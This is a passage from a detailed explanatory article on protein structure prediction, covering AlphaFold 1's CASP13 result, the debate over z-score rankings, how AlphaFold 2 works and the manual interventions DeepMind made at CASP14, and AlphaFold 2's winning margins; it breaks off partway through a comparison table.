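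| | Zhang's group | Xu's group (RaptorX) | AlphaFold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the alignment | contacts | distances, reduced to an upper and a lower limit | full distribution of distances |
| Folding method | I-TASSER's random search | CNS, a simpler program that fits a model to the limits | gradient descent |
| Energy function | the same for every protein | none | a new one for each target |
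| Templates | yes | no | no |

All three groups started from a multiple sequence alignment and used deep networks or contacts predicted by them. Xu had posted a preprint on predicting distances instead of contacts a few weeks before the results came out, and some researchers expected him to win. AlQuraishi believed that Xu and DeepMind had reached the idea independently. MULTICOM, a system from Jianlin Cheng's group at the University of Missouri, also used distance predictions from a deep network. Hou, Wu and colleagues report in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (2019) that it came third both with and without templates.

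Other parts of AlphaFold 1 were even older. Researchers had built energy functions for individual proteins since at least 2012, but few groups used them. Dilated networks were common elsewhere in machine learning. DeepMind was the first at CASP to keep the whole distance distribution, where Xu kept only a summary of it, and to make the result smooth enough for gradient descent. The learned reference network was also new, since people had designed earlier reference terms by hand.

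In their slides for the meeting, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro wondered whether some predictors had access to special sequence databases. The databases that DeepMind lists were all open to other groups.

### The margin on free modelling

The 2018 ranking covered 104 domains, of which 31 were free modelling, 12 were on the FM/TBM border and 61 had usable templates. On the 43 harder domains, AlphaFold 1 led by a large margin on every measure that DeepMind reported.

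| Measure | Domains | AlphaFold 1 | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score, FM only | 31 | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Summed z-score, FM and FM/TBM | 43 | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| Domains with a TM-score of 0.7 or more | 43 | 24 | 14 |

Zhang's human group was the runner-up on z-scores. The z-score totals use each group's best of five models and the assessors' formula, which combines GDT_TS with QCS, a second measure of overall shape. AlphaFold 1's lead of 20.1 over 43 domains is a little under half a standard deviation per domain. The last row doesn't depend on how other groups did, because it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. AlphaFold 1 reached that threshold for 56 per cent of the domains and its nearest rival for 33 per cent.

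AlphaFold 1 averaged 61.4 on GDT_TS, and its models scored 70 or more on 11 of the 43 domains. An average at that level usually means the fold is correct but the atomic detail is unreliable. Senior and colleagues themselves wrote that free-modelling predictions couldn't yet support a detailed understanding of hard structures.

The free-modelling assessors also picked the best model for each domain by eye, using several scores as a guide. AlphaFold 1 had nearly twice as many of these best models as the next group. Since the assessors worked blind and looked at the models directly, this is good evidence that the ranking formula didn't produce the lead. Abriata and Dal Peraro also recalculated their ranking with GDT_TS alone and with QCS alone, and the top groups stayed the same.

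AlphaFold 1 did not have the best model for every target. Six groups from outside the top five each had the only best model for some target, among them Baker's group on T0975-D1 and Jones's on T1010-D1. On 12 hard domains, many groups came close to atomic accuracy for the backbone. For one of these, T1008-D1, the assessors counted 126 models in the best cluster and showed one from a group other than AlphaFold's. At the other extreme, the best cluster for T0968s2-D1 had only 12 models, and an AlphaFold 1 model represented it.

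The whole field improved at CASP13. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the trend line for the best models stayed above a GDT_TS of 60 even for the hardest targets. The average of the six best groups on each target showed a similar but weaker trend. The targets were about as hard as in the previous two rounds, so easier proteins can't explain the gain.

### The case that z-scores flattered AlphaFold 1

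Someone posting on the CASP forum congratulated DeepMind but questioned the ranking, arguing that a group with a new method can get a high z-score more easily than a group whose models resemble everyone else's. The poster instead averaged plain GDT scores over 112 domains, which put Zhang's group first, MULTICOM second and AlphaFold 1 third. The table shows the top five groups on that list alongside CASP's own totals, which use GDT_TS z-scores and the final set of 104 domains.

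| Group | Average GDT, 112 domains | Summed z-score, floor −2.0 | Summed z-score, floor 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 71.72 | 107.6 | 108.2 |
| MULTICOM | 70.98 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| AlphaFold 1 | 70.53 | 120.4 | 128.1 |
| Zhang-Server | 69.33 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| QUARK | 69.24 | 91.0 | 91.6 |

If a share p of the groups all get the same high score on a domain and the rest all get the same low score, each successful group has a z-score of √((1 − p)/p), whatever the two scores are. With 98 groups, one that succeeds alone gets 9.8. If ten succeed, each gets 3.0, and if half succeed, each gets 1.0, even though the models are equally good in all three cases. Template-based targets are mostly like the last case, since many groups find the same template, so a group gains little by doing well on them.

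A high z-score, though, comes from a rare success. A conventional program gets the full 9.8 if it alone finds the right fold, and an unusual method gets nothing extra if its models are the same as everyone else's. Contests like CASP also exist to find rare successes on hard targets. The forum argument is therefore right about the arithmetic, but its use of the word "new" is misleading.

The zero floor does favour newcomers. Kryshtafovych et al. explain in their account of the CASP12 evaluation that they used it to avoid punishing groups too hard for trying novel strategies. The two columns of totals show that the floor adds 7.6 points to AlphaFold 1's score, which is the amount it lost on below-average domains. Zhang's group, which was hardly ever below average, gains 0.6. Without the floor, a domain can't count for less than −2.0, so AlphaFold 1 must have been below average on at least four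 domains.

AlphaFold 1 led by 12.8 when its failures counted and by 19.9 with the zero floor, so the floor alone did not put it first.

The plain average also has a bias, because one domain on which a group falls 40 points behind cancels out ten on which it is 4 points ahead. Zhang's average lead of 1.19 points over AlphaFold 1 comes to about 133 points over 112 domains, and three or four bad failures would be enough to account for that. The forum writer noted that AlphaFold 1 had done badly on quite a few targets. Most of the domains also had templates, which Zhang's programs used and AlphaFold 1 didn't.

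A biologist in 2018 with an ordinary protein, quite possibly one with a known relative, would have done about as well with Zhang's models as with AlphaFold 1's. The official template-based rankings are consistent with this. AlphaFold 1 came fourth on first models and first on the best of five, and AlQuraishi gives first place in the category to Zhang's group. DeepMind evidently had good models among its five but didn't always put the right one first. This was still a remarkable result for a system that didn't use templates. On two of the harder template-based domains, its first model scored 12 GDT_TS points higher than any other group's.

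The objection fails for free modelling, because the count of 24 domains against 14 doesn't use z-scores. Almost all of AlphaFold 1's overall lead also seems to come from free modelling. Its lead over Zhang's group was 20.1 on the 43 hard domains and 19.9 on all 104 with the zero floor. The two totals use different formulas, so the comparison is rough, but AlphaFold 1 probably had little or no lead on the other 61.

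### Zhang's human and server entries

The forum table also shows how much the three-week stage helped a strong laboratory. Zhang's human entry averaged 71.72 and his server 69.33, a gap of 2.39 points, which is twice the gap between the human entry and AlphaFold 1. On summed z-scores with the −2.0 floor, the human entry led the server by 18.6 points, more than AlphaFold 1's lead over the human entry.

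Four years earlier, Zhang's servers had done slightly better than his human group. The human group's extra 2.39 points in 2018 can't all be credited to human judgement, because the group also had more time and access to other laboratories' server models, which were much better than in 2014. Manual work probably accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Zhang's automated server beat every entry in the forum table except Zhang's human group, MULTICOM and AlphaFold 1. In CASP's overall ranking with negative z-scores counted as zero, Baker's human group came 16th and its server came 32nd.

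### How AlQuraishi read the result

AlQuraishi's essay is the best-known account of how the result looked to the people who lost. To measure the advance, he plotted the average GDT_TS of the top two groups in free modelling at each contest from CASP10 on, then used the usual gain per round to project a score for 2018. The runner-up, Zhang's group, matched the projection almost exactly. AlphaFold 1 improved by about 1.8 times the expected amount, which AlQuraishi called roughly "two CASPs in one".

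DeepMind was a little less than one round, or two years, ahead of the best academic group. AlQuraishi cautioned against relying too heavily on this figure, since it rests on only a few contests and the difficulty of targets varies. The rate of progress he used for comparison was also fast for the field. He added that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 had been about as large in absolute terms and had made few headlines. On the stricter GDT_HA score, AlphaFold 1 was still far from a solution.

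If the new trend held, he expected that predicting a protein's overall shape would arguably be solved within two more contests, with an average GDT_TS of about 85, but he saw no particular reason to think it would. A company like DeepMind enters a field only once, he wrote, and the gain from its engineering might not repeat.

He attributed about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement to simple ideas, chiefly the use of the full distance distribution as an energy function and the learned reference network, and the other half to the engineering of the distance network. He thought the reference network had made a large difference, but in DeepMind's later tests, removing it reduced accuracy only slightly. The tests do support him on the distances, which mattered far more than anything else.

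Many academics at the meeting thought DeepMind had won because of Alphabet's money. That is hard to believe of the finished system, which took five days to train on eight graphics processors, something many university laboratories could have managed. But DeepMind had tried and discarded many other designs, including more complicated folding methods. AlQuraishi thought the team was unlikely to have found its simple solution without the staff and computers to work through ideas so quickly. Senior and colleagues don't report how much computing the discarded designs took, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

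*AlphaFold @ CASP13* describes academics moving from fear to relief to some belittling. They feared that DeepMind had found a brilliant insight they had all missed. When they learned that its ideas were close to their own, some began to describe the result as an incremental gain with a large budget behind it. Their underlying worry was about careers, since much of the best machine learning research had already moved to companies and structure prediction might go the same way. AlQuraishi found it ironic that people who had spent their careers trying to make crystallographers obsolete now feared becoming obsolete themselves.

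A team of about ten people had beaten dozens of groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them, and AlQuraishi harshly criticised his own profession for the way it worked. Laboratories kept their methods secret until each CASP was over, so the field learned from its mistakes only once every two years. In 2018 Xu had the better predictions and Zhang the better folding engine, but neither knew in time what the other had. AlQuraishi argued that a combination of the two might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. University laboratories also had almost no professional software engineers. He was even harsher about the drug companies, which had spent almost nothing on the problem although they had far more to gain from predicted structures than Alphabet did.

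The combined system was a guess, since nobody had built it. But AlQuraishi also made a prediction that can be checked: academic groups would improve substantially, and fairly quickly, if he was right about the ideas. *CopulaNet* reports a later test on the 31 free-modelling domains from 2018. AlphaFold 1's models from the contest had an average TM-score of 0.580, and trRosetta, a newer program from Baker's laboratory, averaged 0.584. ProFOLD, which the paper introduces, averaged 0.662 and beat AlphaFold 1 on 24 of the 31 domains.

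These results were not blind, because the developers of both newer programs could see the 2018 structures and study DeepMind's published method. AlphaFold 1 had neither advantage. Although trRosetta matched AlphaFold 1 on average, it reached a TM-score of 0.7 on only 7 domains, against AlphaFold 1's 12. Still, academic groups had more or less closed the 2018 gap with methods of the same general kind. By then, DeepMind had moved on to a different design for the next contest.

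## How AlphaFold 2 worked and what its team did by hand

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered at CASP14 in 2020, is a new system rather than an improved version of AlphaFold 1. John Jumper, the first author of the papers that describe it, said in his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), that the team spent time after the 2018 contest on predicting structures without any evolutionary information, to work out how to build physics into a neural network. The finished system does use evolutionary information, but differently from AlphaFold 1.

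AlphaFold 1 worked in separate stages. A network predicted distances, and gradient descent then searched for a structure that fitted them. DeepMind trained the network on distances and backbone angles, so the network could not learn from misplaced atoms in the final structure. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that takes in the alignment and returns atomic coordinates. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) call this end-to-end prediction in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. During training, an error in an atom's position can lead to corrections in every layer.

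### What goes in

The network receives the target's sequence, a multiple sequence alignment and, where they exist, the structures of a few related proteins as templates, which AlphaFold 1 did not use. Standard search programs collect the related sequences from several databases. One of these, the Big Fantastic Database, was new and holds about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families, many of them from soil and sea water. DeepMind released it publicly, and several other CASP teams used it.

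AlphaFold 2's network takes the aligned sequences themselves as input, whereas AlphaFold 1's took a Potts model of the alignment. In its abstract for the contest, published in CASP's 2020 book of abstracts, DeepMind says this change lets the network ignore irrelevant sequences and extract much more information from the rest, especially when there are few of them.

The network keeps its working results in two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has a cell for every pair of residues in the target. Each cell holds a list of numbers. Each cell in the pair table starts with the types of the two residues and how far apart they are along the chain, and all separations above 32 places count as the same. Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a line-by-line walkthrough of the paper, points out that the pair table contains no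 information from the alignment at first.

### The Evoformer

The Evoformer, the largest part of the network, is a stack of 48 blocks that update both tables. Several of its steps use attention, a standard operation in which each cell takes a weighted average of what other cells hold. Leaving out some detail, the weight that cell i gives to cell j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√c + bᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√c + bᵢₘ)

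The network computes q and k, two lists of c numbers, from the contents of the cells, and the weight is large when the lists match. The extra term b comes from the pair table. If two cells match equally well but one has a b that is higher by 2, that cell gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the other.

Each block does four main things:

1. Within each row of the alignment table, every position gathers information from the other positions in the same sequence. The pair table supplies the b term, so pairs that already look close in space influence each other more.
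2. Within each column, every sequence gathers information from the other sequences at that position.
3. For each pair of columns, the network multiplies the entries for the two positions in every sequence, adds up the products and passes the result to the pair table.
4. The network updates each cell of the pair table using the triangles that its two residues form with every third residue.

The third step detects columns that change together, as the older coupling programs did. Those programs ran once, before folding, but the Evoformer repeats the step in every block, after the pair table has already influenced how the network processes the alignment.

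The triangles are based on a geometric rule that limits the distances among any three residues. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 apart. AlphaFold 1's distance table could break this rule, and gradient descent then produced a compromise. AlphaFold 2 updates the cell for A and C using the cells for A–B and B–C, for every possible B, but no formula forces the distances to agree. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper for the journal, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that many researchers, his own group among them, had been trying to enforce the triangle rule mathematically. DeepMind only made it easy for the relevant cells to exchange information and left the network to learn the rule.

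### Placing the residues

The structure module turns the tables into a structure. It treats the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle of three atoms. All the triangles start with the same position and orientation. In each of eight rounds, the network calculates a shift and a rotation for every triangle.

Nothing holds neighbouring triangles in the chain together while they move, so the network can correct all parts of a protein at once. In Rosetta and AlphaFold 1, a change at one point moves everything further along the chain. Small additional networks predict the side-chain angles. Finally, a short run of gradient descent with a conventional physical energy function fixes broken bonds and clashes, but doesn't raise the structure's GDT score.

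The module uses a form of attention that DeepMind calls invariant point attention. For each residue, it places several points in space relative to that residue's triangle. The attention weight between two residues falls as the squared distance between their points grows, so residues that are close together tend to influence each other most. Because the points move with the triangles, rotating the whole protein doesn't change the result.

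The network then runs up to three more times with its own output as an additional input, a process DeepMind calls recycling. With four passes through 48 blocks, a prediction goes through 192 blocks. To see how the structure developed, Jumper and colleagues kept the main network fixed and trained a separate structure module for each block, which gave them 192 intermediate structures. For LmrP, a transport protein with thousands of known relatives, the two domains took shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein of the COVID-19 virus with very few relatives, the network kept rearranging the structure almost to the end.

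### Training

The main training score is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. Leaving out constants, it is

FAPE = average over k and i of min(c, |xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾|)

where xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from residue k's triangle, yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the true position seen the same way, and c is a cap on the error. Suppose that a model has two domains of equal size, each with the correct shape, but joined at the wrong angle. Seen from a residue in the first domain, every atom of that domain is in the right place and most atoms of the other are far off. About half of all the terms are then close to zero, and the rest cost at most c each. The network gets credit for the correct domains, as in CASP's per-domain scores.

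FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a table of distances cannot do because every distance is the same in both. DeepMind kept distance prediction as a side task. In another side task, it hid parts of the alignment and trained the network to fill them in.

The experimental training data came from the Protein Data Bank, with a cut-off of 30 April 2018, two years before the contest. DeepMind described the data as similar to AlphaFold 1's. To get more examples, the developers used a trained network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences with no experimental structure, and kept the predictions that it scored as reliable. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of its examples from these predictions and 25 per cent from experiment. The new network received only pieces of each protein and a reduced alignment, which made its task harder than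 the first network's. Jumper and colleagues report that this procedure considerably improved accuracy.

Training took about 11 days (one week for the main stage and four days for fine-tuning) on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 processors. The developers needed more than one such run because they first had to train the network that made the extra examples.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy for each residue. This estimate, pLDDT, predicts lDDT, a score from 0 to 100 that compares the distances between nearby atoms in the model with those in the experimental structure. DeepMind tested it on 10,795 protein chains published after the training cut-off. The best straight-line fit was lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so a chain with an estimate of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so the estimates were useful, but some were far from the true score.

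DeepMind used these estimates to choose among its five models for each target. At CASP14, AlphaFold 2's five models averaged 87.32 GDT_TS and its first choices averaged 88.01. Always picking the best model would have given 88.81. The team reported that its choices captured 86 per cent of the possible gain, but the correct share is a little under half. The team appears to have divided the gain of 0.69 by the 0.80 still missing instead of by the whole possible gain of 1.49. The five models were usually so similar that the choice made little difference.

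### Which parts mattered most

Of the effects for which the paper's text gives figures, the largest concerns the alignment. Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins with fewer sequence databases:

| Database removed | Change in mean GDT |
|---|---|
| Big Fantastic Database | −0.4 |
| MGnify (sequences from environmental samples) | −0.7 |
| Both | −6.1 |

Either database could largely replace the other. When a database was left out, accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but a few lost more than 20 points. Accuracy falls sharply when a typical position has fewer than about 30 aligned sequences, and adding more sequences beyond about 100 helps little. The older coupling methods needed several hundred.

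A chart in the AlphaFold 2 paper shows how removing parts of the network affected its accuracy. AlQuraishi was shocked by how little accuracy changed without invariant point attention, the most talked-about part of the design before publication. By his reading, accuracy also stayed nearly the same without recycling, and dropped considerably only when both were missing. One reader of his post replied that the chart showed a clear loss from removing recycling alone. The two parts probably do similar work, since both refine an existing structure.

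The other results also suggest that the system did not depend on any single idea. The network still produced accurate structures with only one of the two triangle operations, though it did better with both. Learning to fill in hidden parts of the alignment mattered mainly for proteins with few relatives. Researchers later ran similar tests on OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. The parts that mattered most were attention down the columns of the alignment and the small networks that process each cell on its own, according to Paper Notes' *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, a summary of their 2025 study.

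Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tried to find out what the network does with the alignment. They took 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate structures made with Rosetta. Without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures poorly, with an average TM-score of 0.408. They then gave the network each candidate as a template, still without an alignment, and ranked the candidates by its confidence. This ranking had a correlation of 0.925 with the ranking by true quality, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. The method also outperformed every program entered in CASP14's contest for judging models.

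Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like an energy function and used the alignment to find the right region to search. If they are right, the network solves the same two problems as Rosetta, scoring structures and searching for good ones, and does both much better. The evidence that it learned to score structures is strong, but their explanation of how it searches is more of an inference.

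### How DeepMind ran the system at CASP14

DeepMind entered as a human group under the name AlphaFold2 but did not use the server groups' models. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team worked during the contest.

One researcher at a time ran the system and analysed its results, on a weekly rota. A prediction usually took much less than a day, which left time to check it and try again. For every target, the researcher checked whether the estimated confidence was low over the whole chain, whether the distance table contained contacts that were missing from the structure (a possible sign of a second shape), and whether the five models were suspiciously alike. The team also tested the whole system daily, in case a change to the code had made it less accurate.

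When something looked wrong, the team tried to find a workaround for that target, then a general fix that would make the workaround unnecessary. The team submitted almost all predictions without manual changes and intervened substantially on three targets.

**T1044** is an RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, from a virus that infects bacteria. It has 2,180 residues. The organisers had also released nine pieces of it as separate targets. For four of them, a search with the piece alone found few related sequences, while a search with the whole chain found many more. But the network had trained on stretches of 256 residues, and parts of the complete chain came out almost unfolded. The team combined the two approaches:

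1. Search the databases with the whole chain.
2. Cut out the columns of the alignment that belong to each domain, and fold the domains separately.
3. Give the results to the network as artificial templates and fold the whole chain again.
4. Cut the domains out of this structure and submit them.

DeepMind later solved the problem without manual steps by fine-tuning the network on stretches of 384 residues. The table shows GDT_TS for the four pieces that changed most and the average for all nine.

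| Piece | Original system, piece alone | Original system, whole chain | Submitted | Final automatic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1033 | 44.0 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| T1040 | 55.0 | 30.8 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| T1042 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| T1043 | 16.6 | 53.2 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Average of nine | 67.4 | 76.7 | 85.4 | 86.5 |

**T1064** is ORF8, a protein of the COVID-19 virus. The first alignment had only 19 sequences, and the network's confidence was low. The team found five more sequences in another database. It also built an experimental version of the network with four parallel copies, each free to predict a different structure. The team ran this version repeatedly and ranked the results mostly by pLDDT. Because the new version might have been overconfident, the team first tested it on five other viral proteins with few relatives. It also compared the models with published evidence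 that ORF8 contains nine beta strands.

**T1024** is LmrP, the transport protein, which can open towards the inside or the outside of the cell. The five original models were nearly identical, so they covered only one of the two states. The team sorted the templates by state, but they had little effect because the alignment was so large. When the team cut the alignment to its top 30 sequences, the network followed the templates and produced the other state. One of these models, submitted as the third of five, was closer to the experimental structure than any other group's model. The best TM-score for the complete protein among the five models rose from 0.682 to 0.929. Of the team's interventions, this one probably drew most on knowledge of biology, but it did little for the main ranking because the separate domains were already accurate.

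The team also reports smaller changes to seven other targets:

- On T1074 and T1080, it repeated the final clean-up with looser settings.
- On T1057, T1100, T1055 and T1060s2, it replaced one or two of the lower-ranked models.
- On T1070, it replaced the fourth and fifth models, which raised the best-of-five score for one domain by 4.28 points.

None of the others changed the scores.

### What the manual work was worth

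Across all 92 domains, the three main interventions raised the average GDT_TS of AlphaFold 2's first models by 1.14 points, from about 86.9 to 88.0, compared with the automatic system as it stood when each target was released. When DeepMind reran every target with the automatic system from the end of the contest, the advantage of the manual work shrank to 0.01 points on first models and 0.35 on the best of five.

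The rerun makes the system look slightly more independent than it was, because people had improved it after seeing where it failed on these same targets. But the main fix, training on longer stretches of protein, applies to any long protein, and the team already used the improved version on several later targets in the contest. The final system could evidently have matched the submitted results without manual help. The manual work can't explain much of AlphaFold 2's win, by a summed z-score of 244.0 to the runner-up's 90.8.

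The winner at CASP14 was therefore also an expert team using tools. Its members knew that a transport protein has two states, read papers about ORF8 and repaired their software during the contest. Rival groups worked in similar ways. AILON, an entry from a Korean company, combined contact predictions from four existing programs and checked some of its models against knowledge of structural biology and protein function. Most of the difference between the teams lay in the software that each had before the first target arrived.

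### Staff, computing and working habits

CASP's abstract book lists 30 authors for the AlphaFold2 entry, all but one at DeepMind. It lists four for AILON and 15 for iPhord, a joint entry from a Shanghai research institute and the technology company Huawei. AlQuraishi had put DeepMind's 2018 team at about ten. Author lists are only a rough guide to effort, but few university laboratories could have assigned 30 people to one system.

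DeepMind also used far more computing than in 2018. A training run took about 1,400 core-days, against 40 processor-days for AlphaFold 1, although the processors differ and the figures are not strictly comparable. Neither total includes the designs that DeepMind tried and dropped. DeepMind did most of its computing before the contest, and each prediction took little by comparison. With the contest settings, the published code takes about nine minutes per model on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 residues. Rosetta groups had to run a new search for every target, and in 2014 Baker's server used about five and a half processor-years on each difficult sequence.

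After reading the paper, AlQuraishi thought DeepMind had saved a great deal of computing by training on pieces of proteins and through other careful engineering. He had expected nearly the opposite, that DeepMind had used computing power to get through problems that others would have had to solve cleverly. One exception was that DeepMind averaged several runs of the network at the contest, which made prediction about eight times slower for almost no gain. He thought universities would find the professional software engineering harder to copy than the hardware.

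Jumper made a similar argument about data in a 2025 talk, quoted in *John Jumper* (2025). He said that AlphaFold 2 trained on 1 per cent of the data was at least as accurate as AlphaFold 1, so the research was worth a hundredfold increase in data. This is his own comparison and leaves out the extra computing, but it fits what is known about the training data, which were public and much the same as in 2018.

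Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi guessed that academic groups would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold 2, while a friend of his said two. After reading the paper, he changed his estimate to at least five or six years. Nobody can test these estimates, because DeepMind published the method and code in July 2021.

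## CASP14 in 2020: how large the margin was

AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 with a summed z-score of 244.0 over 92 domains. The runner-up, David Baker's group, scored 90.8. The assessors knew the winner only as group 427. At an online meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said the group had either almost solved the problem or "cheated somehow", according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, an article from another assessor's group.

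CASP's blind design makes cheating difficult, and how experimenters used some of the models makes it very unlikely. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that CASP14 models helped experimenters solve three difficult crystal structures and build a fourth from a cryo-EM map. Nobody could have copied these structures, because the experimenters hadn't yet solved them.

### The ranking

These are the top eight groups in CASP's ranking by GDT_TS, using first models and a floor of −2.0.

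| Rank | Group | Type | Summed z-score | Average per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AlphaFold2 | human | 244.0 | 2.65 |
| 2 | BAKER | human | 90.8 | 0.99 |
| 3 | BAKER-experimental | human | 89.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | FEIG-R2 | human | 72.5 | 0.79 |
| 5 | Zhang | human | 67.9 | 0.74 |
| 6 | MULTICOM | human | 63.3 | 0.69 |
| 7 | tFold_human | human | 61.3 | 0.67 |
| 8 | Zhang-Server | server | 60.9 | 0.66 |

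AlphaFold 2's total is the same when below-average scores are counted as zero, so it never scored below average on the 92 domains. In 2018, below-average scores had lowered AlphaFold 1's total by 7.6 points.

The first total is 2.7 times the second, and *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* puts the ratio at between two and three, depending on the class of target. A z-score of zero stands for the average entrant, not a useless model, so this ratio doesn't mean that AlphaFold 2's models were 2.7 times as accurate. Suppose the average GDT_TS on a domain is 60 and the standard deviation is 10. A z-score of 2.65 then means a GDT_TS of 86.5, and 0.99 means 69.9, so the better model scores 24 per cent higher. If the weakest groups dropped out and the average rose to 65 with the same spread, the same two models would get z-scores of 2.15 and 0.49, a ratio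 of 4.4.

AlphaFold 1's 2018 total of 68.3 covers only the 43 harder domains and uses a different formula, so it isn't directly comparable with 244.0. The 2018 sum calculated most like the 2020 one is 120.4 over 104 domains, or 1.16 per domain.

AlphaFold's lead over the runner-up is slightly safer to compare between 2018 and 2020 than its total scores, though it still depends on how widely the other groups' scores were spread. On the harder domains, the lead was about 0.47 standard deviations per domain in 2018 and 1.49 in 2020. Over all domains, it was 0.12 in 2018 and 1.67 in 2020.

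### The margin in accuracy

In their paper on the contest, Jumper and colleagues report a median GDT_TS of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2. The average for its first models was 88.0, lowered by the failures described below.

The best GDT_TS comparison with the rest of the field comes from the topology assessors, who judge the domains without good templates. Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*, report that AlphaFold 2's first models averaged 84.6 on 38 such domains. The best first models from the other 145 groups, picked separately for each domain, averaged 66.5. AlphaFold 2 therefore led the combined best of its rivals by 18 points, and its lead over any single group was larger.

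Jumper and colleagues reported the margin as a distance in their *Nature* paper. For 87 domains, they measured the RMSD, or average error in position, of the alpha carbons after leaving out the worst 5 per cent of residues.

| Median error | AlphaFold 2 | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å (0.85 to 1.16) | 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0) |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å (1.2 to 1.6) | 3.5 Å (3.1 to 4.2) |

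The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which Jumper and colleagues estimated by resampling the domains 10,000 times. They don't overlap, so the lead doesn't depend on a lucky choice of proteins. A typical AlphaFold 2 backbone was off by less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. With an error of 2.8 ångströms, the chain usually follows the right path, but a residue can be most of the way to its neighbour's position, and a chemist can't rely on the model to show which side chains touch.

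In their review *Protein Structure Prediction*, Huang, Kong and colleagues (2023) calculated average TM-scores for several groups by difficulty class, also on 87 domains.

| Group | All | TBM-easy | TBM-hard | FM/TBM | FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| BAKER | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| FEIG-R2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Zhang-Server | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
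| BAKER-ROSETTASERVER | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

AlphaFold 2's lead grew from 0.10 on the easiest class to 0.23 on free modelling, but its z-scores did not rise with difficulty. They averaged 2.51 on the difficult domains and 2.65 on all domains, so they must have been at least as high where templates existed, even though the formulas differ slightly. The rivals' models resembled one another on the easier domains, so a small gain in accuracy gave AlphaFold 2 a high z-score.

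In 2020 AlphaFold 2 also led on proteins with relatives of known structure, where the Zhang group's template methods had roughly matched DeepMind in 2018. For everyday use, the lead was probably smaller than the overall figures suggest. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that most CASP targets, including those with templates, are harder than a new structure picked at random from the Protein Data Bank.

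### The 38 difficult domains

AlphaFold 2 had the best first model on 36 of the 38 domains. Of its first models, 33 scored above 70 on GDT_TS (reported by the assessors as 86 per cent), 29 above 80 and 14 above 90.

The result hardly depended on the choice of score. Kinch and colleagues tried 25 ways of ranking the groups, and the same seven ranked highest in 20 of them, with AlphaFold 2 far ahead. Its lead was greatest on scores that check the side chains. On seven hard domains with sharp experimental data, it averaged 62.6 out of 100 on one such score, against 29.8 for the next-best models. Part of this lead came from better backbones, since a side chain can't be in the right place if its backbone isn't.

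By a looser standard, the gap narrows a good deal. The share of the 38 domains on which each group got the fold right, with a GDT_TS above 50, was:

- AlphaFold 2: almost all
- BAKER-experimental: almost 80 per cent
- BAKER: 74 per cent
- QUARK, a server from Zhang's laboratory: 63 per cent
- Zhang-Server: 61 per cent

Baker's group predicted the general shape of a difficult protein correctly about three times in four, but a biologist who needed to know which atoms line a pocket would have needed AlphaFold 2. The other groups also beat the best available template on 35 of the 38 domains, so they were doing far more than copying known structures.

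The size of the gap varied widely between proteins. On about 40 per cent of the domains, some other group's first model came within 15 per cent of AlphaFold 2's score. For T1033, a piece of a viral RNA polymerase, Baker's group scored 75.5, while the average server scored 33.1. T1064, the ORF8 protein of the COVID-19 virus, was at the other extreme, with AlphaFold 2 scoring 87.0 and the next-best model 42.9. That second model came from xianmingpan, a group ranked 99th overall. Luck probably helped it come second, and none of the leading rivals had a good method for that protein.

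AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2020 also showed no relation to protein length. At CASP13, models of difficult domains had come close to atomic detail only for proteins of up to 154 residues. AlphaFold 2's model of T1037, a protein of 404 residues, covered 99 per cent of the structure with an error of 1.6 ångströms.

### What people added and what the method added

Several laboratories entered both a server and a human group in 2020, so the gaps between their entries give a rough idea of how much three weeks and expert attention helped. The table compares these gaps with AlphaFold 2's lead, using CASP's summed z-scores with the −2.0 floor.

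| Comparison | Gap in summed z-score | Gap per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang over Zhang-Server | 7.0 | 0.08 |
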